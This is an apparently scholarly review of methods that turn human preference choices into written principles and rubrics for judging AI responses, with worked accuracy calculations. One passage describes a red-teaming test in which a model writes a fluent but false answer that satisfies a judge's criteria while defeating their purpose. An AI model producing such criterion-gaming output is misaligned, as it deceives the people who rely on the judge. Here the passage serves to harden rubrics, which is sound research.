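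Clifford and colleagues had a good reason to use a majority vote, though. When they ranked principles individually, the top ten included several versions of "provides specific examples", because near-duplicates earn nearly the same score. A majority vote favors principles that correct each other's mistakes.

Their own method, ICAI+, changes how the candidates are produced. It tests each new principle on a sample of up to 100 training comparisons and discards it early if it performs badly. With most models, a principle has to apply to at least 2% of the comparisons after the first 50, and to be right at least 55% of the time once it has cast more than four votes. If its accuracy is between 55% and 65%, ICAI+ gives the model some comparisons where the principle succeeded and some where it failed, and has it rewrite the principle. The rewritten version joins the other candidates. This continues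 until there are 50 principles.

Suppose the principle "select the page that proposes an immediate scan" is right for most older patients and wrong for younger ones. After seeing examples of each, the model might add "unless a dangerous cause is very unlikely at the patient's age". The clinician gave this exception only when an interviewer asked what would have changed her verdict.

The rewritten principles in the paper often have this form. One is to give concrete details about a product's features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". This looks like progress, because the original method had produced principles about hashtags and unnecessary spacing from the same dataset. But raising coverage can also turn a narrow principle into a vague one. The first principle on another rewritten list is to use correct formatting, and another on the same list is to prefer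 "the most correct and complete essential information". The latter applies to almost any question and leaves the model to decide what is correct and essential.

Early filtering can also discard good principles by chance. If a principle would be right on 65% of all comparisons, it still has about a one in four chance of being right on two or fewer of its first five, and ICAI+ would then drop it. Filtering early saves money, because every test requires a call to a language model. ICAI+ used about 2,000 calls to find its principles, compared with about 100 for the original method. It then needed only half as many calls as the original to apply its principles to the data, because it kept half as many principles.

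### Principles that separate responses without explaining choices

In *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a model looks at each pair of responses, names 5 to 15 criteria on which they differ, and scores both responses on each one. The system then repeatedly groups similar criteria and has a model rewrite each group as one. On one dataset, this reduced 3,151 criteria to 711. The researchers kept the 40 that at least ten of the original criteria supported, and chose 20 of these for the final rubric, favouring criteria that were well supported and different from each other.

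A criterion can have plenty of support without explaining people's choices. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so a model will often name length as a criterion, but the longer response may be the chosen one only about half the time. *PReMISE* therefore adds a second selection step. A model scores the chosen and rejected responses in each pair on every well-supported criterion, and the system keeps a criterion only if the chosen response scores higher in a large enough share of the pairs to which it applies.

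This mostly fixes a weakness in the method's own first stage. Inverse Constitutional AI already ranks principles by whether they predict the chosen response, so a principle that is right half the time would also score about zero there.

Dropping such a criterion can also lose useful information. If the clinician prefers longer pages for complicated cases and shorter ones for simple cases, the longer page may win only half the time even though length matters to her in every comparison. An exception like those ICAI+ writes would preserve that preference, but ICAI+ would also miss it if the original principle fell below its accuracy threshold before the model could rewrite it.

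Roy and colleagues also test whether a response can satisfy the wording of a criterion while violating its purpose. One model writes a response intended to do this, a second scores it, and a third decides whether it really does. In their introductory example, a judge told to reward helpful, factual and clear answers gives a high score to a fluent answer that promises a 60-day return period, although the shop allows only 30 days for electronics. When a criterion fails, a model proposes changes such as a maximum score or a clause about what not to reward. Such edits reduced the share of these attempts that succeeded from 46.4% to 36.0%. Extracted principles probably need this test more than the clinician's own criteria do, because the people who made the choices never saw the wording and so can't object to it.

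### Checking each criterion and removing duplicates

In Inverse Constitutional AI, a candidate principle can reach the clustering step even if it doesn't explain the choice it came from. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method that first checks whether the criteria explain the choice. A model writes criteria for one pair of responses, then uses them to judge the same pair. If it picks the wrong response, it revises the criteria and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

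This check is easy to pass. For example, "Select the page with more commas" would pass if the chosen page had more commas. The check shows that a model can recover the choice from the criteria, but it doesn't test whether the criteria would work on the next pair.

The second stage of Auto-Rubric selects a small set of criteria that differ as much as possible in meaning. It measures the variety of a set R by its coding rate:

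C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

Each column of E is the embedding of one criterion, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix, and ε sets how much detail counts. The entries of EᵀE measure how similar the criteria are to each other. The determinant, det, behaves like a volume that is large when the embeddings point in different directions and small when they nearly coincide.

Suppose every embedding has length 1 and ε² is 0.5. A single criterion has a coding rate of ½ ln 3, or about 0.549. For two criteria, the formula simplifies to ½ ln(4 − s²), where s is their similarity, from 0 for unrelated embeddings to 1 for identical ones.

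| Second criterion | Similarity to the first | Coding rate | Gain from adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same criterion again | 1 | 0.549 | 0 |
| A close paraphrase | 0.9 | 0.580 | 0.031 |
| An unrelated criterion | 0 | 0.693 | 0.144 |

The algorithm starts with no criteria and keeps adding the one that brings the largest gain, until the gain becomes too small. It then takes a new batch of pairs, generates more criteria, and selects again from the old and new criteria together. In the main experiments, the set stopped changing after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria. A model then organised these under five headings, each with more specific checks.

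The coding rate rewards variety, but it doesn't measure how often a criterion is right or how many pairs it applies to. A strange criterion about commas could raise the rate more than a second important point about ruling out alternatives, because the comma criterion is further in meaning from the rest of the set. Embeddings may also place "prefer the longer page" close to "prefer the shorter page", since both are about length. The algorithm would then treat opposite criteria almost as duplicates and keep whichever came first.

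Xie and colleagues measure each criterion's usefulness after the selection. They calculate its coverage, its accuracy (which they call precision) and its contribution, which is how much the whole set's accuracy falls without it. In the clinician's example, a second copy of P3 would have the same coverage and accuracy as the first but might contribute nothing. Because contribution depends on what else is in the set, it doesn't measure how much the clinician cares about a quality. If two criteria express the same important concern, removing either one may not change the set's accuracy.

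### More reasons for each choice

All of these methods ask a model to explain a choice after a quick look at the two responses. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar et al., 2026) argues that a single explanation misses much of what goes into a complex decision. Its method has a model debate the choice as several personas, then draws the principles from their competing explanations.

For the clinician's first comparison, the personas could be an emergency doctor who cares about the heart attack, a teacher who cares about how the trainee handled the awkward temperature, and a ward nurse who wants a clear plan. A model that answered once might mention only the heart attack, while the debate could bring up all three concerns. Her other choices could then show which concern predicts her verdicts.

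The debate in *Democratic ICAI* is best treated as a way to produce more candidate principles. A more varied set helps because testing can't find a principle that nobody has proposed. But the personas are all the same model, and none has access to the clinician's reasons for choosing the page, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among three people who work with her.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, instead generate a separate rubric for each prompt. They give a model the prompt, both responses and the recorded preference. The model writes hard rules, which come from explicit requirements in the prompt, and principles, which describe more general qualities such as sound reasoning. They call this contrastive rubric generation because the rejected response helps the model identify what the preferred one did right. The model then judges the pair using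 the rubric, and the researchers keep the rubric only if its judgment matches the recorded preference.

For the woman with the knee replacement, such a rubric could require a finding that makes a heart attack less likely, without specifying what a page about a broken wrist should contain. This avoids much of the vagueness of general principles. But thousands of separate rubrics don't summarise what the clinician values, and someone would still have to look for what they have in common. Liu and colleagues use their rubrics to train one model that writes rubrics for new prompts and another that judges responses with them.

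### Reasons that nobody had

The main danger in all of these methods is that a language model will give a plausible reason for any choice, even one that a tired annotator made at random. Its reason is a guess, like those of the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's studies. The prompts also call for a set number of rules, so the model can't answer that the reason is unclear.

Testing on other comparisons removes most of these invented principles, but some will match the choices by luck, as qualities in a repertory grid can. If 100 principles have no connection with the clinician's choices and each applies to 20 comparisons, about six will match the clinician's choice in at least 14. A second set of comparisons would rule out most of those six.

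Testing principles against preference data wouldn't expose a false reason that tends to accompany the true one. This happened with Findeis and colleagues' artificial data, where the real rules are known. One rule was to prefer cats to dogs. One of the resulting lists correctly included a principle about featuring a cat, but also one that favoured "a humorous pet-owner interaction". Another list, which should have contained a rule about colours, had a principle about "stability and confidence in clothing choice". The humour and clothing principles both passed the filter. Someone who saw only the lists couldn't tell that the cat was the real reason and the humour wasn't. The researchers tested these principles on the same 30 comparisons that had produced them, so a larger test might have removed some. But if funny stories about pets were usually about cats, the false principle would pass that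 test too.

The wording of a principle can also suggest a motive that people didn't have. On AlpacaEval, principles that favoured wordy or redundant answers appeared in three of six lists. Findeis and colleagues doubt that the annotators consciously followed such a rule. The prompt that asks for faults may partly explain these principles, since it would lead a model to describe a detailed answer as redundant. When they later tested a nearly identical principle on the full dataset with a smaller model, it applied to only 7.3% of comparisons and was right on 44.7% of those. This result gives little support to the idea that annotators like redundancy, though it covers too few comparisons to settle the matter.

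With every constitution, Findeis and colleagues' software displays a warning that the principles may not be the annotators' reasons for their choices. A principle that no annotator had in mind can still show what a model might learn from the data, as can the features found by regression.

### The model's own preferences

A language model learns preferences from human feedback and other training, and these influence which reasons it proposes. Findeis and colleagues tested a method that writes principles for each new pair of answers without seeing any recorded choices. It got every comparison right on artificial data that rewarded truthful, helpful and polite answers, but got every comparison wrong when they reversed the choices, because its principles reflected the preferences the model had already learned.

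Showing the model the recorded choices reduces this problem, but the model still selects which differences to mention. If the clinician rejects a page because its plan would leave a patient alone overnight, a model that has learned to favour balanced, well-organised writing may cite the page's structure and omit the plan. Testing the model's proposed principles against her other choices would not supply the missing one.

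Checking principles with the same model doesn't solve this. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which writes criteria for judging images, discards any criteria that don't reproduce the original choice, but describes this check as only a "weak safeguard" against errors that reinforce themselves. The check may even add a bias, because the model will more easily write successful criteria for choices it agrees with, and the surviving criteria could over-represent those choices. In the clinician's case, the choices that reflect her unusual expertise might be the first to disappear.

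Researchers sometimes want the model's own preferences. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* aims to make a model's existing knowledge of human preferences explicit, so that it can judge images more consistently. *OpenRubrics* also includes preferences from other models, since two reward models ranked the answers that language models wrote for its science and medical data. Criteria drawn from those rankings explain what the reward models favoured, and a doctor might disagree with those criteria.

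Clifford and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI on PRISM with two different models and got very different lists of principles. The list from DeepSeek v3.1 included principles about understanding the user's concern and the context of relationships, while the list from GPT-4o mini included advice on managing cash flow and not mentioning earlier failed recipes. The two lists predicted people's choices about equally well. This was one pair of runs, which the researchers picked because the accuracies were so close, and two runs of the same model might also have produced different lists. The comparison is still a good reason not to interpret either list as what PRISM's annotators value. The researchers warn that using language models to explain human decisions can give a "misleading sense of understanding".

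Researchers can reduce the model's influence by starting from reasons that people supply. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) extends Inverse Constitutional AI by grounding its principles in human reasons and values. Survey respondents overwhelmingly preferred the resulting constitution. A model trained on it emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination more than one trained on an Inverse Constitutional AI list, though the two performed about equally well on benchmarks. But people might prefer a constitution because it sounds admirable, even if they don't judge by it, and they can be wrong about the reasons for their choices.

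Asking the clinician to approve a finished list has the same weakness, because it is easy to agree with a plausible principle. A researcher could test for this by adding equally plausible principles that the clinician's choices contradict. If she approves those just as readily, her approval of the others is weak evidence of how she judges.

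## How much of the preference signal do extracted criteria recover?

Suppose a list of principles predicts which page the clinician chose in 78 of 100 held-out comparisons. How good that result is depends on how often random guessing, a language model without the list, or the clinician herself repeating the comparisons would match her original choices. Published scores for extracted criteria range from about 60% to just over 80%, but researchers measured them against different targets, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better criteria.

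### What to compare a score with

Guessing would get about 50 of the 100 comparisons right, so only the 28 correct predictions beyond that can reflect knowledge of the clinician's preferences.

A language model that has never seen her choices will usually predict them better than guessing would, because it has learned from its training data what people tend to like. If it picks the same page as she did 74 times when told only to choose the better argument, the list has added just 4 correct predictions, and that difference could be luck.

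Suppose a list of extracted criteria predicts 78 of a clinician's choices correctly. A reward model can be trained on the clinician's choices without expressing the criteria in words. If it predicts 85 correctly, the list must have missed something predictable. If it also predicts 78, the remaining choices might be unpredictable, or both methods might have missed the same thing.

The highest possible score is rarely 100%, because people don't always agree with each other or with themselves. Suppose the clinician rereads the 100 pairs of pages after she has forgotten them, and repeats her earlier choice for 82. We would expect this if she had a 90% chance each time of choosing the page she generally prefers, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Even a perfect description of her preferences would then predict only 90% of her choices.

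With a ceiling like this, we can calculate how much of the available signal the criteria recover:

recovered share = (accuracy − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

For the clinician's list, the recovered share is (78 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 70%. This estimate is rough. With only 100 comparisons, the list's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 70% to 86%, so the recovered share could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

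### How disagreement between people limits accuracy

Suppose several people compare the same two responses, and each has a 70% chance of picking the one most people prefer. Two of them agree if both pick it or both pick the other, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Someone who always predicts the popular response would be right for 70% of individual choices. This rate is higher because only one rater's random errors affect it, while both raters' errors affect agreement between two people. Criteria can therefore match people's choices more often than people match each other without reflecting better judgment.

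Agreement between raters doesn't determine the ceiling by itself. Two raters would also agree 58% of the time if everyone chose the same response for 16% of the pairs and picked at random for the rest. Nobody could then predict more than 58% of the choices. In general, if raters choose independently and two of them agree with probability *a*, the ceiling lies between *a* and

½ + ½√(2*a* − 1)

It reaches the upper value only when people are equally divided on every pair. Researchers need many raters per pair to measure its actual value, and most preference datasets don't have that many.

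The ceiling also depends on whether the predictor knows who is judging. If half the clinicians reward decisiveness and half penalise it, no one can predict an unnamed clinician's choice between two pages that differ only in decisiveness, but the choice may be easy to predict if the clinician is known.

### Principles that contradict the model's own preferences

Findeis and colleagues first tested extracted principles on their artificial datasets, each built from three known rules with ten pairs of responses per rule. The conventional dataset used rules that language models generally accept, the reversed dataset used the opposite rules, and the neutral dataset used rules such as preferring lemon ice cream to raspberry. The extracted principles helped GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduce the choices in the reversed and neutral datasets. In the conventional dataset, the model already agreed with most of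 the choices without the principles, leaving little room for improvement.

The same thing happened with real human choices from AlpacaEval. For each run, the researchers extracted principles from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others, taking the majority vote of four annotators as the correct answer. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators very slightly less often with the principles than without them.

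The researchers then reversed every recorded choice and repeated the experiment. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% when given principles extracted from those choices. When the researchers used all 648 comparisons, half to extract the principles and half to test them, agreement rose from 34% to 61%.

The reversed test is more informative because a useless list can't pass it. An uninstructed model that agrees with 27% of the reversed choices must agree with about 73% of the originals. A list containing only "select the better response" would therefore also score about 73% on the original data, and we couldn't learn anything about the annotators from that score. On the reversed data, the same list would score 27%. To reach 66% there, the principles have to change which responses the model chooses.

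The extracted principles could still be quite crude. The single principle "select the worse response" would score about 73% on the reversed data if the model followed it perfectly, which is more than the extracted principles achieved. Findeis and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the uninstructed model, and found that it worked on some datasets but couldn't adapt to all of them. The reversed test therefore shows that a short list can overrule a model's own preferences, but not that the list captures the finer distinctions people make. The rules about ice cream test this better, because a model can't follow them just by picking the better or worse response, but each rule had only ten examples.

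A low score may also result from the model that applies the principles. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing on the reversed AlpacaEval data, even with the same lists written by GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude models followed the best of these lists better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, but not as well as GPT-4o.

Findeis and colleagues also extracted principles for two individual users of Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), who had made 9 and 12 choices. Each user's three principles helped a model predict that user's choices but not the other's. The researchers had too little data to hold out any choices for testing, so this is weak evidence that the users' tastes differ. A rule unrelated to a user's preferences has about a 2% chance of matching at least eight of nine choices. Because the method tests many rules, some would probably fit one user and fail on the other even if both had the same taste.

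### Criteria written by a crowd

Most research infers criteria from choices. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a project at OpenAI, collected both choices and criteria. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 requests to a chatbot on subjects where people's values differ, such as universal basic income. For each request, they ranked four answers, then rated six prepared criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add and rate their own criteria.

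After removing unusable material, the researchers had 986 requests with about 15 criteria each. The criteria often conflict. For example, on a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, raters gave positive average ratings both to a criterion against adding moral or religious commentary and to one in favor of including relevant Islamic context. The researchers therefore also made a shorter version with up to four popular, compatible criteria per request.

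In the full version, each criterion that an answer satisfies adds to the total its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with an average of 6 from 16 people adds 6 × 2 = 12, while one that only its author rated, with a 9, adds 9. The researchers then divide the total by the highest possible score. The short version uses only the share of criteria that the answer satisfies.

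To test the scores, the researchers recruited 982 people (685 previous participants and 297 new ones) and used 140 of the requests. For each request, people ranked three answers. The first was the answer that the original participants had liked best. The other two were a language model's rewrites of that answer, one to satisfy additional criteria and the other to be generally clearer and more helpful.

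When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. This held for both versions of the criteria and for new and returning participants. The researchers also averaged everyone's rankings into one ordering for each request. The full criteria matched that ordering on 75% of the pairs, and the short version matched it on 76%.

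These two results can describe the same performance. Suppose the criteria pick the crowd's favourite in 75% of pairs, and each person has a 70% chance of sharing the crowd's preference. The criteria will then match an individual's choice 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of the time. The recovered share is 50% in both cases, calculated as (60 − 50)/(70 − 50) for individuals and (75 − 50)/(100 − 50) for the crowd. The 70% is an assumption, and people agree more on some pairs than on others, but the calculation shows that the crowd figure can be higher simply because averaging removes individual variation.

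Hitzig and colleagues also plot how often two raters of the same pair chose the same winner, but they don't give the value in the text. This agreement rate corresponds to the 58% in the earlier example, not the 70% ceiling. If two raters agreed 60% of the time, the ceiling would be between 60% and 72%, and criteria that predicted 60% of choices would have recovered between 45% and 100% of the signal.

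The appendix reports a less favorable result on the four answers from the original study, where the full criteria matched the crowd's ordering for 61% of pairs and the short version for 58%. We would expect higher agreement here than in the follow-up, because people wrote the criteria after reading these answers. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly because the original answers had a wider range of scores. But in the follow-up, large differences in score predicted people's preferences better than small ones did, so a wider range should have made the task easier.

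A likelier explanation is that the original answers expressed different points of view, while the follow-up used three versions of one popular answer. People may have liked a rewritten answer partly because it was more thorough, which would also have helped it satisfy more criteria. The generally improved version controls for some of this, but perhaps not all. The crowd's original ordering was probably also fairly noisy, with about 17 people per request. Even so, the 61% may be a better guide to how well criteria predict choices between answers that express different values.

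The comparison also doesn't include a language model that picks the better answer without criteria, which might have matched the crowd fairly often too. The result for the short version is more instructive, because its four equally weighted criteria did as well as about fifteen with carefully calculated weights. Dawes similarly found that equal weights could predict as well as fitted ones.

### How much a trained model finds that readable features miss

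Movva and colleagues used a trained reward model to estimate the ceiling and compared its predictions with those of a regression on the 32 features their method found in each dataset. They measured both with AUC, the chance that a model gives response A a higher probability of winning in a random pair where A won than in a random pair where A lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

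| Dataset | Reward model's AUC | Features' AUC | Share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.672 | 67% |

Human-readable features recovered about two-thirds of what the reward model could predict. This share would be lower if a better reward model could predict more, but a larger one did hardly any better, with 68.7% accuracy on Community Alignment compared with 68.6% for the smaller model.

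The weak result on HH-RLHF comes mostly from the embeddings. AUC fell from 0.789 to 0.647 with a regression on the whole embedding, and then to 0.587 when the method reduced the embedding to 32 features. Adding information about how the prompt and response relate raised the embedding's AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. This suggests that some of the missing criteria depend on what the user asked, as the clinician's rule about waiting until morning depends on the patient.

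The two-thirds figure applies to the numerical features, not to their written descriptions. When a language model scored responses using only the descriptions, its scores correlated with the features' actual values at an average of 0.33, and about 20 of the 32 descriptions in a typical dataset passed the significance test. Someone with only the descriptions would probably recover much less than two-thirds.

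They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because people could choose between those answers based on correctness, which embeddings are unlikely to capture. The results are therefore most relevant to matters of taste and value. Much of what the clinician looks for, such as whether a finding really counts against a heart attack, is closer to the questions they removed.

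### How much a written profile keeps about one person

A list of criteria for a whole dataset captures little of how its judges differ. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a short profile of the values behind some of a person's past ratings. A second model, trained on other people's ratings, then used the profile to predict the person's ratings of other items.

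The researchers measured how much each kind of information about a person improved these predictions. The prediction model assigns a probability to every possible rating, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the person's actual rating. Suppose that probability is 0.5 with no information about the person, 0.66 with the person's past ratings, and 0.62 with only the profile. The losses are then 1 bit, about 0.60 bits, and about 0.69 bits. The past ratings reduce the loss by 0.40 bits and the profile reduces it by 0.31, so the profile keeps about 77% of the useful information. In practice, the researchers average the loss over many ratings before comparing.

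The best profiles kept over 70% on all four larger datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgements. But the "raters" in the moral dataset are individual values, rights and duties instead of people, so that dataset may suit written profiles unusually well.

The 70% is a share only of the information that distinguishes one person from another. If nearly everyone objects to slurs, the model already predicts this without a profile, so a criterion about slurs would save no bits, however strongly people felt about it. The 70% is also limited to what the model could learn from a person's past ratings, which may leave out much about them. A profile could therefore keep 70% of that information and still leave most of the person's ratings hard to predict.

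Sorensen and colleagues also tried PRISM, their only dataset of choices between chatbot answers. It had about 8,000 choices from 1,400 people, and the results were too noisy for firm conclusions. The 70% figure therefore doesn't cover this kind of data, which most extracted principles come from.

The profiles seem to affect predictions through their meaning. Another language model, shown pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions, correctly matched the predictions to the profiles 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. Differences between people were also sometimes simple. For toxic language, sorting everyone into two groups, each with a shared profile, kept 60% of the information. The two profiles described people with a high or a low tolerance for offensive language.

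### A benchmark score from 70 pairs

Xie and colleagues report what looks like the best result. The language model Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on RewardBench2, a benchmark for models that judge responses, using criteria that Auto-Rubric extracted from 70 preference pairs. A reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.20%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the signal in human preferences is "highly compressible".

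But the score doesn't measure how much of the signal in those 70 pairs the criteria recovered. RewardBench2 has its own questions and correct answers, on topics such as safety, mathematics and following instructions, and the people who made the original choices never judged them. One of the two datasets that Xie and colleagues extracted criteria from contained GPT-4's scores of the responses rather than human choices.

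Without the criteria, Qwen3-8B scored 6.54 points lower, at about 74%. Guessing gives 25% on the benchmark's safety questions. If that applies to the whole benchmark, about 49 of the model's 56 points above chance came from its earlier training, and the criteria extracted from 70 pairs added the rest. A 6.54-point improvement from so few examples is still useful to someone building an automatic judge, but it isn't evidence that 70 pairs contain as much information as 26 million.

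### Planting a signal to see whether a method finds it

A method may find no criteria because the data contains none or because the method is too weak to detect them. Researchers can tell these cases apart, at least partly, by adding a known preference to the data and checking whether the method recovers it.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, did this with a method that divides each person's preferences into a shared part and a personal part. Both parts are directions in a reward model's embeddings rather than written criteria, but the same kind of test would work for a list of principles.

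The first experiment used 60 simulated users with known tastes, who often disagreed about the same responses. One shared direction predicted 52% of these users' choices, while directions fitted to each user predicted 91%. The second experiment planted a preference in real response pairs from PRISM by dividing the users into two groups with opposite tastes and altering the embeddings to match. Accuracy was about 54% without a planted preference and about 83% with a fairly strong one.

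On the real choices in PRISM and Community Alignment, the personal part did not reliably improve accuracy. Removing it changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though the typical user had made about 225 choices. The shared part raised accuracy from about 64% for the original reward model to about 67%.

The planted tests make it unlikely that the method missed a strong, simple difference between users, but they don't rule out weaker ones, as Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge. Movva and colleagues found a small difference in Community Alignment, where personal weights for paragraphs or lists improved the AUC by about 1.1% with 16 conversations from each person. People in these datasets probably have personal tastes, but those tastes explain few of their choices.

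A method can predict choices well without finding the right preferences. In further tests with invented users, Eldagla and colleagues found that only about half of the users had a fitted direction that resembled their own real tastes more than anyone else's. Putting a direction into words is even harder. The researchers defined concepts such as fluency by having a language model write contrasting examples, but two models given identical instructions produced rather different directions, and for repetition the directions pointed partly opposite ways.

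The same project shows why a score above the plausible ceiling is suspect. When the researchers compared their method with an earlier one, LoRe, they found that LoRe's published code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from the punctuation. Held-out accuracy was about 98%, and it fell to about 59% after the researchers corrected the formatting. Testing on held-out data hadn't exposed the fault because the held-out pairs had it too.

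Someone extracting the clinician's criteria could run a similar check by labeling real pairs of pages with a known rule, such as preferring the page that gives a finding against each alternative, and then reversing a tenth of the labels to imitate her inconsistency. If the method doesn't recover that rule from 100 pairs, its failure to find such a rule in her real choices is only weak evidence that she doesn't use one. Repeating the test with a rule that decides only a fifth of the pairs would show how easily the method misses her less common criteria.

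### Which figures can be compared

| Result | What the method predicted | Figure | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues, reversed AlpacaEval choices | Reversed majority votes | 27% to 66%, and 34% to 61% with more data | Each other, and the same model without principles |
| Hitzig and colleagues, individuals | One person's choice between two answers | A little over 60% | Other accuracies for individual choices, but only after allowing for different ceilings |
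| Hitzig and colleagues, crowd | The order of two answers in an averaged ranking | 75–76% in the follow-up, 58–61% in the original study | Each other, with caution, because the answers differed; not accuracies for individual choices |
| Movva and colleagues | Individual choices, using numerical features | 67% of a reward model's gain in AUC | The shares for the five separate datasets |
| Sorensen and colleagues | One person's ratings, using a written profile | Over 70% of the information in past ratings | The same measure for demographics or group profiles |
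| Xie and colleagues | A benchmark's correct answers | 80.91% | Other judges on RewardBench2, especially the same model without criteria |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | Individual choices, using a shared direction | About 67% | The original reward model's 64% on the same data |

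## How far do the written criteria alone settle the verdict?

Extracted criteria have to be applied before they yield a choice between two pages, so any accuracy figure for them partly reflects the model that applied them. Findeis and colleagues acknowledged that a constitution may be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, which leaves the model room for interpretation. Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters by keeping the list of principles fixed and changing how they applied it.

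### From votes to a verdict

The work involves three roles. A discoverer proposes principles after seeing pairs of responses and which response in each pair people chose. An annotator takes each principle separately and records whether it favours response A, favours response B or doesn't apply. An executor turns the whole list into one verdict. The same language model often does all three jobs, so the decisions involved in executing the list are easy to overlook.

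Suppose a model has extracted five principles from the clinician's choices, and an annotator has applied them to two new pages.

| Select the page that... | Accuracy on her earlier choices | Page it favours |
|---|---|---|
| rules out fatal alternatives before allowing a delay | 90% | A |
| gives a finding against each alternative it names | 83% | B |
| reports the findings that count against its diagnosis | 75% | B |
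| says what each proposed test could change | 68% | A |
| says what would prove the diagnosis wrong | 60% | B |

A majority vote picks page B by three to two. A priority vote follows the most accurate principle that applies, so it picks page A. The clinician would probably pick A too, because she rejects dangerous delays whatever the page's other merits. But if the most accurate principle had been about clear headings, the majority vote might have been closer to her view. The five principles don't specify which rule to use. A language model that receives them can count votes, follow one principle or rely on its own opinion, and its answer won't show which it did.

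### Changing only the executor

Clifford and colleagues paired three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM) with six language models, giving 18 combinations. For each, they built one constitution of 30 principles with the original Inverse Constitutional AI method and another with ICAI+, which weeds out and rewrites weak principles. They then tested five executors on held-out choices. Two of these, a single decision tree and LightGBM (which adds up many small trees), learned from the training votes how to combine principles.

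| Executor | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles | Agreement with the language model, original | Agreement with the language model, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

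With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote reached opposite verdicts on 26.6% of pairs. Exactly one of them must match the human choice on each of these pairs, so we can calculate from their accuracies that the language model did so on about 57% of them. With the refined principles, they disagreed on 21.6% of pairs, and the language model matched the human choice on about 52% of those. The language model's way of combining the principles therefore changed many verdicts but raised accuracy only slightly.

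With the original principles, the language model had a small but consistent advantage over the majority vote, winning in 17 of the 18 combinations and tying in the other. With refined principles it won in only 11, and the remaining gap came entirely from GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models. The other five averaged 66.0% as judges and 66.1% by majority vote.

The researchers think a language model can make up for a poor list of criteria by supplying missing ones and using its own preferences to settle conflicts between them. Overfitting to the training data, where the majority vote scored 69.5%, probably contributed too. Whenever a narrow principle applies, a majority vote gives it the same weight as the others even if it fitted the training data by accident, while a language model can ignore it.

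The judge may also have had more information than the annotator, because its prompt includes the user's request and the annotator's prompt has no separate place for one. Unless the two texts contained the request, an annotator could hardly apply a principle with an exception for "when the prompt requests brevity".

### Why a decision tree struggles to count votes

The decision tree did worst, which is surprising because a large enough tree can represent any way of combining votes, including a majority. A tree branches on one principle's vote at a time until it reaches a leaf with a verdict. The difficulty is that counting votes this way requires a large tree.

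A decision tree needs few leaves to represent a priority vote. It checks the most accurate principle first, stops if that principle favours either page, and otherwise moves to the next. Five principles need 11 leaves, two for each principle and one for when none applies.

Suppose instead that the tree has to reproduce a majority vote, and that all five principles favour one page or the other. There are 32 possible patterns of votes, and A wins in 16 of them. A leaf can safely return A only after the tree has found three votes for A, because otherwise the votes it hasn't checked could give B the majority. That leaves at most two votes unchecked, so one leaf covers at most four patterns, and the tree needs at least four leaves just for A's wins. For any odd number of principles *d*, the same argument gives a minimum of

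2^(*d* − 1) / 2^((*d* − 1)/2) = 2^((*d* − 1)/2)

leaves. For 29 principles this is 16,384, compared with 59 for a priority vote.

Nobody could read a tree that large, and a few hundred comparisons couldn't train it reliably. Researchers therefore keep trees small, and small trees tend to behave like priority votes. With refined principles, the decision tree and the priority vote agreed on 95.5% of pairs. The lemma concerns exact reproduction, so a small tree could still approximate a majority vote. The lemma also doesn't show that people count votes. A clinician who fails every dangerous plan and then weighs the rest does something between a priority vote and a majority vote.

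### Different readings of the same principle

A majority vote is easy to check, but a language model still has to decide which response each principle favours. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same principles to the same pairs. When two models both thought that an original principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time. Refining the principles raised this only to 73.0%. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for the original principles, but its tables show that it is for the refined ones.) When one model repeated the task, its votes matched its earlier ones 80.5% of the time.

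Much of the disagreement between models came from GPT-5.4-nano. Without it, average agreement on the original principles was about 75%. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed 79.9% of the time, almost as often as a typical model agreed with itself. Stronger models may interpret principles more similarly, but they could also share a misreading.
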